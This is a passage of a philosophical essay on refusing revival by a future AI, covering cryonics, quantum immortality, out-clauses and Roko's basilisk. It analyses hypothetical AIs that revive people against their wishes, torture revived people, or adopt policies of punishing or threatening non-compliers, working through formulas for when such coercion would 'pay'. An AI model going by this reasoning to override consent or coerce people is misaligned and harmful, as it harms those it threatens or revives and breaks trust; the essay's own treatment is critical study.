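The relative share is at least as easy to manipulate. In the forum post *Magic by forgetting*, Turchin imagines having a rare disease and meditating until he has forgotten it. In that blank state he is identical to many other meditators, of whom only one in a thousand is ill. If his next moment is a random draw from theirs, he is almost certain to be healthy. A commenter objected that this can't change the proportion of people who are ill. Turchin then worked through a case with three copies, one of them ill. The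 ill copy has a 2/3 chance of becoming healthy, but each of the two healthy copies has a 1/3 chance of becoming ill, so the expected gain is zero.

He asked whether it might still benefit an ill copy who didn't care about the other two. The commenter agreed that it would, but pointed out that equally selfish healthy copies would refuse to take part.

Turchin's other reason comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. The world branches constantly, so any one version of me occupies a shrinking share of the whole. Turchin argues that since this shrinking never affects my decisions, my total share can't matter.

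I don't think this follows, because branching alone doesn't reduce the sum. If the world splits in two and I am in both halves, the halves add up to what I had before. Multiplying the value of all my current options by the same tiny number also doesn't change which is best, just as dividing 90G − 10L and G − 2L by a trillion doesn't change which is larger. Refusing resurrection is different, because it changes how many of the branches contain Anna.

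In the critic's strongest example, a person faces ten minutes of agony, at −5,000 units of value per moment, followed by certain death. She can add ten trillion years at −4,999. This would raise her average from −5,000 to almost −4,999, so a rule based only on averages favours it, although it is a far worse fate.

A defender of the relative share could answer that moments within one life add up, and that only different futures should be averaged. The same problem then arises across futures. Suppose one in 1,000 of Anna's possible futures contains a revival worth −5,000, and she can change this so that all of them contain a revival worth −4,999. Her average revival improves slightly, but she goes from very probably staying dead to certain torment. The total share is a much more sensible guide for a choice about whether to exist again.

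### If every future really happens

The relative share has more appeal if the 1,000 futures are all real. Some versions of Anna will then certainly wake up, instead of a single Anna facing a 1% risk of a hostile revival. The versions who never wake have no experiences to worry about.

The blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain (2012), found this persuasive. If the universe is big enough to contain copies of everyone, people who skip cryonics will still wake up somewhere, only in a smaller proportion of worlds. Alexander saw no personal loss in that. He reasoned that most universes probably don't contain him anyway, because his parents met through a series of unlikely events, and that doesn't bother him. Commenters replied that someone who doesn't mind existing in fewer worlds should also accept a gamble that kills him in most of them, provided the surviving copies do well. Alexander agreed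 that this followed for a purely selfish person if the physics and the theory of identity were right, but he expected to refuse such a gamble to protect his sanity.

Papineau (2003) discusses that gamble in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*. A box has a 50% chance of filling with poison, and you have some incentive to get in. On the many-worlds view, your only successor walks out unharmed. Papineau distinguishes two rules for deciding. The first weighs outcomes only for the successors you will have and favours getting in, while the second also weighs outcomes in which you have no successor and favours staying out. The first rule corresponds to the relative share and the second to the total share.

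Papineau sees no good reason to adopt the first rule. One could defend it by claiming that only experiences have value, so an outcome without any can be ignored. But people can reasonably care whether their garden flourishes after they die. And if surviving is good, then not surviving is worse by comparison, whatever number we give it. The defence would also wrongly imply that death is harmless in a single world.

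O'Brien (2025) takes the other side in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, arguing that a self-interested calculation should leave out branches without a survivor rather than count them as zero. O'Brien compares this to asking what sort of home you could provide if you had a child. Your income in the futures where you stay childless doesn't affect the answer.

That is true of that question. But someone deciding whether to have a child does need to think about the futures in which they don't have one. Anna is making the same kind of decision, because she is choosing how many of her futures she will exist in.

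O'Brien could reply that a purely self-interested Anna has nothing to compare in the empty branches. The paper concedes that the dispute may come down to what people care about, with no objective fact to settle it. It also restricts the claim to the value a person gets from her own experiences, so anyone who worries about a bereaved family has to count every branch. The position is consistent, but it has consequences few people would accept. Turchin himself says that a cancer patient who believes in this kind of immortality should prefer risky surgery to long chemotherapy, because he will only observe outcomes in which he lives. Taken strictly, the rule would favour an operation that cured 1 patient in 100 and killed the rest over a treatment that saved 90 in 100 but left them permanently tired.

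Many worlds may also make the total more important. O'Brien discusses the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that your successors in different branches are different people, so one person's gain doesn't make up for another's loss. If all 1,000 futures are real, ten of them contain an Anna in torment. Ninety happy Annas in other futures improve the average but don't help those ten, unless benevolent AIs could somehow rescue them by running copies of their minds.

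### Choosing which survivors to be among

Some writers apply the same reasoning to cryonics. Turchin supposes that cryonics gives a person a 0.1% chance of reaching the year 2100, compared with one in a million without it. Suppose the universe is large enough that some version of her is bound to get there. If she signs up, nearly all the versions who do will have been cryonics patients. If she doesn't, they will have survived by stranger means. Some will have aged for decades without dying. Others may be in the hands of an AI that tortures people forever, which is unlikely but is one of the few ways to stay human almost indefinitely. On this view, declining cryonics makes her survival more likely to be of one of these worse kinds.

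A commenter on the forum post *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* used the same kind of reasoning to justify not signing up for cryonics. The commenter argued that if you survive through cryonics, you probably wake up in a world where few other people survived, whereas anything that saved you without it probably saved many others too, which sounds nicer. The argument can therefore support either choice, depending on a guess about which improbable worlds are more pleasant. Even certain survival doesn't guarantee a good life, as Miller and Turchin accept in a later discussion of such arguments.

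On Turchin's figures, Anna reaches 2100 in 1 of a million futures without cryonics and in about 1,001 with it. If half of the strange survivals are hostile but only a tenth of the cryonics revivals are, signing up cuts the hostile share of her survivals from 50% to about 10%. It also raises the expected number of hostile outcomes from 0.5 to 100.5 in a million and adds 900 good revivals. Whether that is a good trade depends on how G compares with L, as in the single-world case.

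### Waking up, and choosing beforehand

Suppose Anna wrote the note, died, and now wakes up in an unfamiliar room, remembering that she refused. The friend's warning is correct at this point, because being revived despite her refusal is evidence that her reviver is hostile. In the example, she should now think this 50% likely, compared with 10% if she had never refused.

It gives her no reason to regret the note, though. The hostile revivers would have woken her with or without it, and so would the ten benevolent ones who didn't honour it. The note made a difference only in the 80 futures where she never woke up.

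The mistake is to apply the waking Anna's 50% to the evening when she was deciding what to write. Papineau calls the equivalent mistake in the box case "premature renormalization". Someone who climbs out of the box is certain they survived, but that doesn't mean they should have been certain before climbing in.

A puzzle from Miller and Turchin shows how strange the results of this step can be. Before going to sleep, Miller guesses the tenth digit of π. Seven coins are tossed in the night, and he lives only if his guess was right or all seven land heads. The guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance of all landing heads. If he wakes up, he can therefore be about 93% confident that he guessed correctly. But suppose he is sure he will wake up, because some branch always contains a survivor. Then it seems he should already be 93% confident before he falls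 asleep, though he has learned nothing about π since guessing. Miller and Turchin treat this as a real dilemma, but someone who treats the evening and the morning as separate questions would be 10% confident before sleeping and 93% confident after waking.

When Anna decides whether to refuse, the main decision theories all use the total share. A causal decision theorist judges the note by its effects. The note would stop 80 benevolent revivers and no hostile ones, so Anna shouldn't write it if she would welcome a good revival. She should remove the means of revival only if L is more than about 11G.

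An evidential decision theorist gets the same results, unless her refusal is also evidence about how AI development is going. Turchin links evidential decision theory with the relative share because, he says, the theory considers only experiences that exist. But Anna hasn't yet observed herself waking up, so her calculation still includes the futures in which she never does, with a value of zero.

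An updateless agent compares whole policies across all 1,000 futures, so her calculation is the same too. Turchin adds that she should consider everyone who reasons as she does. If they all sign up for cryonics, the companies will have more money for research, which raises each person's chance of a good revival.

The updateless agent doesn't revise these weights after she wakes up, but she may still act the same way as an agent who does. Suppose the reviver asks Anna where to find her dead sister's letters, so that it can revive her sister too. Helping is worth 1 if the reviver is benevolent and −5 if it is hostile. If Anna never refused resurrection, the policy of helping scores 90 × 1 − 10 × 5 = 40, so she should help. If she did refuse, it scores 10 × 1 − 10 × 5 = −40, so she should keep quiet. In that second case, a causal or evidential decision theorist who has updated to a 50% chance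 that the reviver is hostile gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2, and also keeps quiet. The updateless agent and the other two could disagree only if the reviver's treatment of Anna depended on what it expected her to do.

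## Would a future AI honour a refusal, and which refusals change anything?

The number of revivers who would do as Anna asked depends on how she refuses, because somebody different has to act on each kind of refusal.

| What Anna does | Who has to act on it | Which revivers it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "do not revive me" | the reviver | those that find the note, understand it and choose to follow it |
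| Sets conditions for her revival | the organisation storing her brain, and the reviver | those willing to wait or change their plans |
| Signs an out-clause, which ends her preservation if certain events occur | the organisation, before a hostile reviver takes over | any that need her brain, if the organisation acts in time |
| Declines preservation | nobody | any that need her brain |

### Notes and conditions

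Anna's note can't stop a reviver who wants to hurt her, but some harmful revivers might be careless or greedy instead. Commenters on the 2015 forum post *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* imagined a future in which anybody could download a scan of a preserved brain. Children would run the scans to learn programming, and search companies would make the scans read web pages all day. People like that may obey the law even though they don't care about Anna. If the law requires the dead person's consent, and 4 of her 10 hostile revivers are companies that would obey it, the note cuts her hostile revivals from 10 to 6.

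One commenter worried that revival might be thousands of years away, when nobody could read the note. That risk seems minor, since an AI able to rebuild a mind could probably read a dead language. It is more likely to understand the note but find it quaint. When a cryonics customer posted his draft revival instructions for comment, someone asked him to imagine having to wake a man from centuries ago who had left a letter full of demands about consecrated ground and holy water. You would read the letter with interest, but you probably wouldn't follow its demands.

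The customer wanted to come back only on certain terms. For example, he didn't want his mind run on software whose code nobody could inspect. A commenter told him that these were only requests and a malicious reviver would ignore them. He agreed, but he was thinking of a friendly reviver who leaves the default password on a router, so that a hacker breaks in and puts the revived mind to work. Conditions are probably most useful with well-meaning revivers like this, who would take precautions if someone told them which ones mattered.

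Existing contracts give such wishes little force. Members record their choices in Alcor's *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement Addendum*, including whether to preserve the whole body or only the head, what to do with badly damaged remains, and who gets any leftover money. The form has no section on the conditions for revival. In its *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership*, Alcor promises "good faith efforts" to follow members' choices but keeps "sole and absolute discretion" over whether it does. Members also agree not to sign anything that contradicts the agreement or might stop Alcor from preserving them. If Anna were a member, a separate document telling Alcor to end her preservation could put her in breach of contract, unless an officer had accepted it in writing.

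### The out-clause

The 2015 post proposed that people arrange this kind of ending. Before she dies, a person lists events that would make her want her preservation to stop, such as the approach of an unfriendly AI or a dictator's army about to take over the world. If one of them happens, the organisation takes her brain out of storage.

A commenter objected that in the worst futures, whoever revived her wouldn't care about her wishes. The post's author replied that the organisation would act earlier, when the warning signs had appeared but people who did care still had her brain. The commenter accepted this, but pointed out that an AI might turn on everyone without warning.

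One commenter warned that the organisation could misread the instructions and that vague wording could give cover to corruption, as vague laws do, but was still about 65% sure that the clause was worth having. Another added that the organisation might understand and agree but be unable to act, because the takeover was too fast or a new law forbade it.

An Alcor customer said in a separate discussion that he would trust a cryonics company to carry out such an instruction only if someone he knew there personally took responsibility for it. Alcor's form does let the company end a member's preservation, but for its own legal or financial reasons. According to a writer hired by Nectome, which offers the aldehyde method, the company does accept such conditions and is prepared to cremate a client to keep her from a malicious AI.

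Suppose the organisation would act in time in 4 of Anna's 10 hostile futures, and would respond to a false alarm in 9 of the 90 benevolent ones. With G and L as before, her options are worth:

- Stay revivable, with no clause: 90G − 10L
- Out-clause: 81G − 6L
- No preservation, few records: G − 2L

The clause is better than doing nothing when L is above 2.25G, and better than declining preservation when L is below 20G. If the organisation would act in time in only 1 of the 10 hostile futures, the clause is the best option only when L is between 9G and about 11.4G. Its value therefore depends heavily on how much warning there would be, which nobody knows.

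One commenter argued that nobody could give informed consent to an out-clause because we have only a vague idea of the future. Another thought that knowing the probabilities should be enough, but someone replied that we don't know those either. A third described a future in which there had been a nuclear war but everybody was telekinetic, a possibility that someone who had listed nuclear war as a trigger would never have considered. But people who sign up for preservation don't know the probabilities either, so if this objection rules out the out-clause, it rules out preservation too.

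The most useful reply suggested asking for deferral instead. Its author would want an out-clause only to avoid endless torture, which he thought unlikely because it would require an entity both able to revive him and motivated to torment him. In any other bad period, he would rather stay in storage until things improved, and an out-clause would remove that option. If things never improved, he thought he would most likely be forgotten and never revived.

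This is good advice if the times are bad but the people looking after Anna mean well. A false alarm would then only delay her revival. The advice doesn't protect her from an AI that seizes the storage site, because her brain would still be there.

### Preservation when AI risk is high

The forum post *Cryonics support is a cached thought?* argued that cryonics becomes less attractive if advanced AI is both close and dangerous, and that some cryonics supporters hadn't noticed. A commenter tested this with a cost-benefit script for signing up. He assumed that by 2030 medicine would extend lives faster than people aged. Under that assumption, signing up wasn't worth the cost at any age, presumably because most people could expect to live until 2030 anyway. Adding a 40% risk of extinction before 2035 didn't change the result.

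Another commenter said that preservation can't protect anyone from human extinction, but that if AI arrives soon, a preserved person needs the organisation to survive for a much shorter time. Anna's note would also have less time to get lost. But a faster transition would probably give less warning to an organisation trying to carry out an out-clause.

These estimates are about whether revival would happen at all, but Anna worries about who would do it. In the 2025 exchange that annabelle started, the Alcor customer argued that a hostile AI could use living brains more easily than frozen ones. Annabelle answered that living people can at least react to events. The reply was that an AI which wanted to use people would be unlikely to announce its plans if doing so let them escape.

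The argument about cost is persuasive if the AI only wants minds to work for it. Someone in the 2015 discussion suggested that such an AI could even make new minds that don't object to the work. But an AI might want people from Anna's century in particular, perhaps to study them. Another commenter feared a future society that punished its ancestors for eating meat. Its motive would be revenge rather than influencing people's choices. In either case, if Anna had been dead for a hundred years, living brains would be no substitute for hers. Declining preservation protects her mainly from revivers who want people from her time.

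### Traps in well-meaning hands

The "trap" objection to cryonics gives Anna a reason to worry about benevolent revivers too. It targets an argument that goes back to Robert Ettinger, who first seriously proposed cryonics in 1964. If preservation works, you get more life, and if it fails, you stay dead, as you would have anyway. Leaving aside the price of $80,000 or more, preservation is then "weakly dominant", meaning it is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better.

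That stops being true as soon as one possible outcome is worse than staying dead. In a 2024 article, Story argues that such outcomes exist, and that the objection doesn't require an estimate of their probability as long as they are realistic enough to take seriously. Story sets aside the idea that we live in a simulation whose makers will punish cryonics users with billions of years of agony, because no evidence supports it. Story considers painful research on revived people more realistic, because intelligent beings already harm others when it suits them, and a person from the past would be a rare source of information.

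Ettinger told people who feared they would dislike the future that they could always leave it, for instance by climbing back into the freezer, but someone in a trap can't leave. Story doesn't think we can be sure that a society advanced enough to revive the dead would be too decent to trap them, and points out that decent people can also create traps. A virtual world might have a rule against leaving that is sound in almost every case but traps the one revived person who can't adapt. In Story's shorter essay for the Prindle Institute (2022), preservation damages a woman's brain, and advanced technology then keeps her alive for centuries with severe dementia.

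This changes the value of Anna's note. In the earlier calculation it didn't protect her from anything, because every revival it prevented was a good one. Now suppose that 9 of the 90 benevolent revivals would end in traps as bad as a hostile revival, and that benevolent revivers would still honour the note in 80 of the 90 futures. Of the 10 benevolent revivals that remain, 1 would be a trap:

- No refusal: 81G − 19L
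- Written note: 9G − 11L

The note still has no effect on the 10 hostile revivals, but it prevents 8 of the 9 traps. It is worth writing if L is more than 9G.

Story concludes only that cryonics isn't a risk-free bet. It might still be worth the risk, but to establish that, someone would have to show that traps are unlikely, and the good intentions of today's cryonics organisations don't show that.

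Story's other objection is that living in the distant future would probably change what a person wants, as having a first child does. Someone from 400 BCE couldn't have judged whether life in the present-day United States would be good for them. If that is right, Anna can't confidently put a value on G. She also can't be confident that she would hate an ordinary life in the future, so the objection also weakens the case for refusing. It applies much less to her fear of torture, because she can be fairly sure that torture would be bad for her whatever else changed.

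### Should a benevolent AI take "no" literally?

Turchin thinks a future AI probably shouldn't honour Anna's refusal, because she might not have refused if she had known how refusing affects the hostile share of her revivals. But if she bases her decision on the total share, she could know this and still refuse.

A simpler argument supports the same conclusion. Anna's fear of a cruel AI doesn't apply to a benevolent AI that reads her note. Someone who turns down a lift because she thinks the driver is drunk might accept one from a sober driver. If that fear was Anna's only reason for refusing, leaving her dead wouldn't give her anything she wanted.

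But the AI could be wrong about being benevolent. One participant in the 2015 discussion worried less about an openly hostile AI than about one whose makers had only partly succeeded in making it friendly. That AI might be as sure as a friendly one that Anna would have welcomed it. If it took her note literally, it would leave her alone. Also, if all benevolent AIs reinterpreted refusals, people who meant them would have no way to say so.

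Anna can prevent much of this confusion by giving her reasons. "Do not revive me, however kind you are" leaves little room for interpretation, while "Do not revive me unless you can keep me safe" leaves the AI to judge whether she would be safe. If she leaves the question open, the AI would have to revive her to ask what she meant.

Turchin makes a different proposal for people who died in despair or had grown tired of life. He expects that a future society could solve most of their problems, such as humiliation or intense pain. In extreme cases, where part of a person wants to live and part wants to disappear, the AI would split her into two personalities and switch off the one that wants to disappear.

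This is hard to reconcile with consent. Either the remaining personality is still the same person, revived against her wish, or the AI has made somebody new out of her mind, which she didn't agree to either. People often decide with mixed feelings, and a woman who turns down a marriage proposal with some regret has still refused it. That weakens the defence someone could offer, that the part that wants to live has a claim too. The better reason to hesitate over these refusals is that they may come from suffering that somebody could have relieved. Anna's doesn't, since she has thought about the risks and is still arguing about them with her friend.

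Turchin suggests that the AI replace people who don't want to be in a simulation of history at all with figures that have no conscious experience. One of these figures would appear wherever Anna had been part of somebody else's life. Of the three proposals, this one comes closest to what she asked for, because it creates no conscious copy of her.

A stand-in would work well enough for a neighbour who saw Anna twice a year. Her sister is a harder case, because the stand-in would have to say what Anna would have said over several decades, or the simulated sister would turn out differently from the real one. Working that out might require running something very like Anna's mind. Turchin remarks elsewhere in the paper that if an AI could predict minds without simulating them, it wouldn't need to simulate humanity. So if the AI can make a perfect stand-in without simulating Anna, it may not need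 the simulation at all. Otherwise, it has to choose between a less accurate sister and a simulated Anna.

### Would reviving her against her wish harm her?

Suppose the AI ignores the note and gives Anna a pleasant life. In *Does AI-Resurrection Harm the Dead?*, Burkett (2026) discusses a related question about the actor Val Kilmer, who died before shooting any of his scenes for a film but appears in it through generative AI. The digital Kilmer is more like one of Turchin's stand-ins than a revived person, but the theories Burkett compares also apply to Anna.

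According to hedonism, only pain can be bad for us. The dead feel no pain, so nothing that happens after a person's death can harm her. According to desire theory, something is bad for us if it frustrates our desires, even if we never find out. Burkett gives the example of a teacher whose students mock him behind his back. On this theory, a family can harm a man who wanted cremation by burying him. Kilmer had wanted to be in the film, so using his likeness probably didn't harm him under desire theory.

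But desires change. Burkett once wanted to be a lawyer and is now a philosopher, which clearly doesn't harm him. If only the latest desire counts, a man who wanted cremation all his life but changed his mind in his last five minutes should get a burial. To avoid such puzzles, some philosophers count a desire only if the person has it when the desired thing happens or fails to happen. The dead have no desires, so this version of desire theory rules out harm after death.

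Revival complicates this, because it gives Anna experiences and desires again. Hedonists would say that revival harms her if it is painful but not if it is pleasant, whatever her note said. If her earlier desires count, even a pleasant revival is bad for her in one respect, although it may satisfy other desires she had, such as seeing her sister again. If only present desires count, whether revival is bad for her depends on what she wants once she is awake.

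On that last view, a reviver could ignore every refusal and rely on people being glad afterwards. Turchin's plan for the afterlife includes gradually upgrading the minds of newly revived people to help them adapt. An AI able to do that could presumably also make Anna grateful, and her gratitude would then be poor evidence that it had been right to wake her.

The AI would also have a reason to honour Anna's note even if reviving her did no harm. A doctor who gives a patient a treatment she has refused wrongs her, even if it makes her healthier. An AI would likewise wrong Anna by reviving her if she had made it clear that she didn't want even a kind revival. If she had refused only because she expected a cruel one, it is much less clear that a kind revival would go against her wishes.

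## Would a future AI have a reason to punish people who refused?

So far, the hostile revivers have wanted Anna's labour, her knowledge of the past or simply her suffering. An AI might conceivably also have a reason to be one that punishes anyone who refuses revival, because some people alive today might accept if they expected to be punished for refusing. The idea comes from a 2010 argument now called Roko's basilisk, which was about donating money rather than refusing resurrection.

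### Roko's argument

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted the argument on Less Wrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky had founded. Roko's target was a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky had suggested that such an AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder. Roko tried to show that an AI with this goal might do something monstrous:

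1. A powerful benevolent AI would prevent a huge number of deaths. By its own standards, it would be better if it came into existence sooner, or with greater certainty.
2. People who know about the risks to human survival could help by giving money to reduce them, but few give all they can spare.
3. They would give more if they expected the AI to punish them for holding back.
4. The AI reasons acausally. It treats people's expectations about its conduct as depending on the policy it chooses, although they formed those expectations before it existed.
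5. The good that the extra money does outweighs the suffering of the people it punishes.
6. So the AI would punish people who knew about the risks and didn't give everything.

The threat could only influence people who had thought about it, so only they would be at risk. The argument is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just reading the argument was supposed to be dangerous.

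To a strict utilitarian, step 5 is less absurd than it looks. One forum user estimated that an AI able to prevent all deaths would save about 150,000 lives for each day sooner it arrived. At that rate, a donor who brought it forward by one second would save about 1.7 people. Roko agreed that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "oh-so-very utilitarian".

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with this goal. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that many retellings get this backwards and present the argument as a way of frightening people into donating. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute, Roko sided with the mob and proposed changing the design so that the AI couldn't make such threats.

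In a simpler version, without the benevolence or the donations, Alice lives now, Bob will live later, and each knows the other's source code. Bob's code makes him do things Alice likes if she left him money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice knows this, so she has a reason to pay, even though Bob hasn't been born and has never sent her a message.

Suppose the money is worth 10 to Bob and punishing Alice would cost him 1. If Bob follows causal decision theory (CDT), Alice can see from his code that he would never spend 1 to punish her, since punishment can't change a refusal that has already happened, so she keeps her money. If he follows a logical decision theory, he regards Alice's accurate model of him as running the same code he runs, so his decision about how to treat people who don't pay also determines what Alice finds when she reads the code. If that makes her pay, he gets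 10 without spending the 1. Whether she should pay is a separate question, but the case depends on Alice being able to read Bob's code, and nobody can read the code of an AI that doesn't exist yet.

### The deletion and the myth

Yudkowsky deleted the post, rebuked Roko partly in capital letters, and banned the topic from the forum for several years. Other users promptly rejected Roko's main points, according to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, but the ban then kept them from explaining this. Outsiders took Yudkowsky's reaction as evidence that the forum's users believed the argument, and a 2014 article in *Slate* described them as "freaked out" by it.

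Yudkowsky later wrote that he never thought Roko's version was correct. He deleted the post because he feared that some repaired version might work, and because nobody stood to gain from reading it. He also admitted that shouting at Roko had been foolish. The ban, which is no longer in force, spread the argument far more than the post had.

### The choice is already in the past

The most obvious objection is that the AI would gain nothing by punishing people afterwards. By the time it exists, everyone it wanted to influence has already decided, so punishing them would use up resources without changing their decisions.

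An AI that follows CDT therefore has no reason to punish Anna for what she did. An AI that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) has no reason to either once it knows what she did, because punishing her would give it no new evidence about her choice. For the same reason, agents that follow either theory take both boxes when the boxes are transparent. An updateless AI, however, may punish her even when doing so no longer benefits it, if punishing looked like the best policy beforehand.

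An AI that follows causal decision theory might still punish people it had reconstructed to frighten the living. But an AI powerful enough to do this could threaten the living directly, and would hardly need to reconstruct someone from the twenty-first century.

One forum user tried to rescue the argument by having the AI commit to punishing refusers before it learned what any particular person had chosen. It would lose a little whenever someone refused, but on average it would gain from being known as an AI that punishes refusal. Someone objected that an AI can't commit to anything before it exists. The defender had already argued that it only needs to commit before it learns what people chose, much as your choice in Newcomb's problem can matter after the predictor has filled the box.

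The answer depends on which decision theory the AI follows. An AI that follows causal decision theory can't influence people by making a commitment after they have chosen. An AI that follows updateless decision theory doesn't need to make the commitment, because it will do whatever it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Whether that would include punishment remains an open question.

### When would a punishing policy pay?

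Let q1 be the chance that a person complies if the AI has a policy of punishing, and q2 the chance that she complies if it doesn't. Let g be what the AI gains from one person's compliance, and c what it costs to punish one person. Per person, the two policies are worth:

- Punish those who don't comply: q1 × g − (1 − q1) × c
- Leave them alone: q2 × g

Punishing pays only if

(q1 − q2)g > (1 − q1)c

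The left side is the value of the extra compliance, and the right side is the cost of punishing everyone who held out.

Suppose g is 10 and c is 1, and the policy raises compliance from 10% to 30%. The AI gains 0.2 × 10 = 2 from the extra compliance and loses 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 by punishing the people who still refuse, so its net gain is 1.3 per person. If 10% comply under either policy, the AI gains 0 × 10 = 0 and loses 0.9. Raising g to a trillion wouldn't help, because it would still be multiplied by zero.

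If punishing takes few resources, it can be worthwhile for the AI even when the threat persuades very few people. If g is a million times c and about 10% of people comply anyway, the policy becomes worthwhile once it persuades roughly one more person in a million. Simulating one tormented person might take a powerful AI almost no resources, so the objection that torture would be wasteful isn't enough. A later defender of the argument suggested that the AI could use even fewer resources by punishing only in a small random selection of worlds, though this would also make the threat less frightening.

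For the benevolent AI that Roko had in mind, c is much larger because it has to include the victim's suffering. If a donor's compliance saves 2 lives and the punishment is as bad as 50 deaths, the policy does more good than harm only when 2 × q1 is more than 50 × (1 − q1), even if nobody would have complied without the threat. This means that over 96% of those who know about the threat must give in. Roko's AI was supposed to demand all of a person's disposable income, and it seems very unlikely that 96% of people would hand that over because of a forum post.

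If a billionaire's donation could bring the AI forward by an hour, however, it would save 6,250 lives, and the policy would be worthwhile at a compliance rate of just 0.8%. A strictly utilitarian AI might then punish only the rich who refused.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI that tortured people in this way wouldn't be benevolent, since torture and threats are contrary to ordinary human values. That seems right, and a better objection to Roko's version than the arithmetic. Roko could reply that our values might turn out to be utilitarian once we had thought them through. But then the problem would be with utilitarianism, or with the method of working out what people want, and a designer could forbid torture whatever the result.

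Later versions of the argument replace the benevolent AI with one that only wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can. This avoids Yudkowsky's objection and makes c small again, unless benevolent AIs elsewhere would retaliate. It also changes the argument's audience. Roko wanted to warn people against building one particular design, but almost nobody is trying to build an AI that tortures people.

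### Why not just let people believe it?

In 2014, Yudkowsky made the more general objection that any AI able to influence people this way would prefer to have them expect punishment without having to carry it out. Punishing people is worthwhile only if they can tell an AI that will follow through from one that won't.

We can add this to the formula. Suppose people comply with probability x if they expect punishment and y if they don't. They expect it with probability a if the AI really will punish them, and with probability b if it won't. Then

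q1 − q2 = (a − b)(x − y)

The second bracket measures how much fear changes people's behaviour. The first measures how well they can foresee what the AI will actually do.

In a simple example, half of the people who expect punishment comply, compared with 10% of everyone else. If people can only guess what the AI will do, 40% of them might expect punishment whether or not it is coming. Compliance is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%. Fear has raised compliance from 10% to 26%, but the AI gets this benefit even if it never punishes anyone. Punishing the 74% who refused would use resources without raising compliance.

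If people foresaw the AI's policy with 90% accuracy, 46% would comply when it was going to punish refusal and 14% would comply when it wasn't. With g at 10 and c at 1, the AI would gain 3.2 from the extra compliance and lose 0.54 by punishing, so it would have a reason to follow through.

Alice has this kind of accuracy because she can read Bob's code. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone on Earth, himself included, knew enough about a future AI to become its target even by trying. The defender of the random-worlds idea replied that people need to understand only the reasoning that leads the AI to punish, not its whole mind, and that this reasoning is short and simple enough for a human to follow.

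But the AI could follow the reasoning without acting on it. It could work through the same steps in an isolated part of its mind and then throw away the conclusion. The defender considered this too, and answered that if a logical decision theorist could rationally throw the conclusion away, then the human was wrong to think the reasoning was sound. That may be so, but the human still needs to know which conclusion the AI would reach, and Yudkowsky said nobody knows that.

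People might find out about the punishment in advance if somebody deliberately built an AI to punish those who refused, and published its code or announced the policy. Such a threat would be much more credible, but it would be an ordinary threat from the AI's builders. Because it would work by being announced, a causal decision theorist would have to take it seriously too.

### From donors to refusers

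Nobody seems to have argued that an AI would punish people for refusing resurrection. Roko and later defenders of his argument discussed only people who fail to help create the AI. Applying the argument to Anna requires working out what the AI would gain if she accepted revival, and on this point her case starts to differ from that of the donors.

A donor's money can bring the AI into existence sooner, but Anna's willingness to be revived can't. An AI that reads her note already exists, and if it is hostile it can ignore the note and revive her anyway. Her refusal doesn't make the AI worse off, so g is zero and the AI can't gain anything by punishing her.

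Declining preservation might disadvantage the AI, because it would have no brain to work with, but it would also leave less of the person to punish.

| How Anna refuses | What a hostile AI loses | Whom it could punish |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a note | nothing, since it can ignore the note | Anna, revived from her brain or records |
| Declines preservation | an accurate source for her mind | a rougher copy, made from her records |
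| Leaves no trace | the brain and the records | nobody it could identify as her |

The AI loses most from the same refusals that make Anna hardest to punish. It might still find someone like her by simulating the whole of history, but that person would be based largely on guesswork. It could punish her sister instead, but this would influence Anna only if Anna foresaw it.

A threat against a rough copy should also worry Anna less. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI could make one, and still a 30% chance that the copy would be her, she should give the threat to herself only 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of the weight she would give it if both were certain.

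The threat could also backfire. Anna refuses because she is afraid of a cruel AI, and an AI that tortures people for refusing is about as cruel as she could imagine. If she learned that such an AI was coming, she might decline preservation and burn her letters. Suppose 60% of people would leave enough behind for the AI to revive them accurately without the policy, but only 50% would with it. Then q1 − q2 is minus 10 percentage points, and no value of g, however large, could make the policy worthwhile for the AI. Roko's commenter who mentioned pitchforks made a similar point about donors.

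We can construct a case in which punishing refusers does benefit the AI. Suppose the AI wants accurate information about our century, so it values each preserved brain at 1, and it loses only 0.001 for each person it punishes. Suppose also that a policy of punishing refusers raises the share of people who choose preservation from 1% to 1.5%. The AI then gains 0.005 per person from the extra brains and loses about 0.001 per person from the punishments, so it should punish.

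The argument depends entirely on the extra half a percentage point. That increase would require people to have good evidence that this AI was coming, that it wanted brains, and that it would punish those who withheld them. They would also have to believe that it could reach them without their brains, and that obeying it would keep them safe. Few people would trust an AI like that with the most accurate record of their minds. A rival AI might also punish people who accept.

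### Revival as a reward

In the discussion of the forum user's rescue attempt, someone asked why the AI would bother with threats when it could use the same resources to reward people who help. Another person replied that a mixture of rewards and punishments would probably work best.

Which is cheaper depends on how many people comply. If k is the cost of rewarding one person, a policy of rewarding helpers pays only if

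(q1 − q2)g > q1 × k

The AI could reward people who comply or punish people who don't. Suppose either policy would raise compliance from 0.5% to 1%, each person's compliance is worth 10 units to the AI, and each reward or punishment uses 1 unit of resources. The extra compliance is worth 0.05 units per person in the population. Rewarding the 1% who comply uses 0.01, leaving a gain of 0.04, while punishing the 99% who refuse uses 0.99, leaving a loss of 0.94. Threats use fewer resources than rewards when nearly everybody complies. Roko's AI makes a demand that very few people would meet, so it should prefer rewards unless each reward uses far more resources than each punishment.

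Revival is an obvious reward to offer to people who have died. The AI could adopt a policy of reviving everyone who helped create it, and people who foresaw this might help. Here too, though, the AI might not follow through. A selfish AI that uses causal decision theory would leave its helpers dead, because reviving them could not affect the help they had already given.

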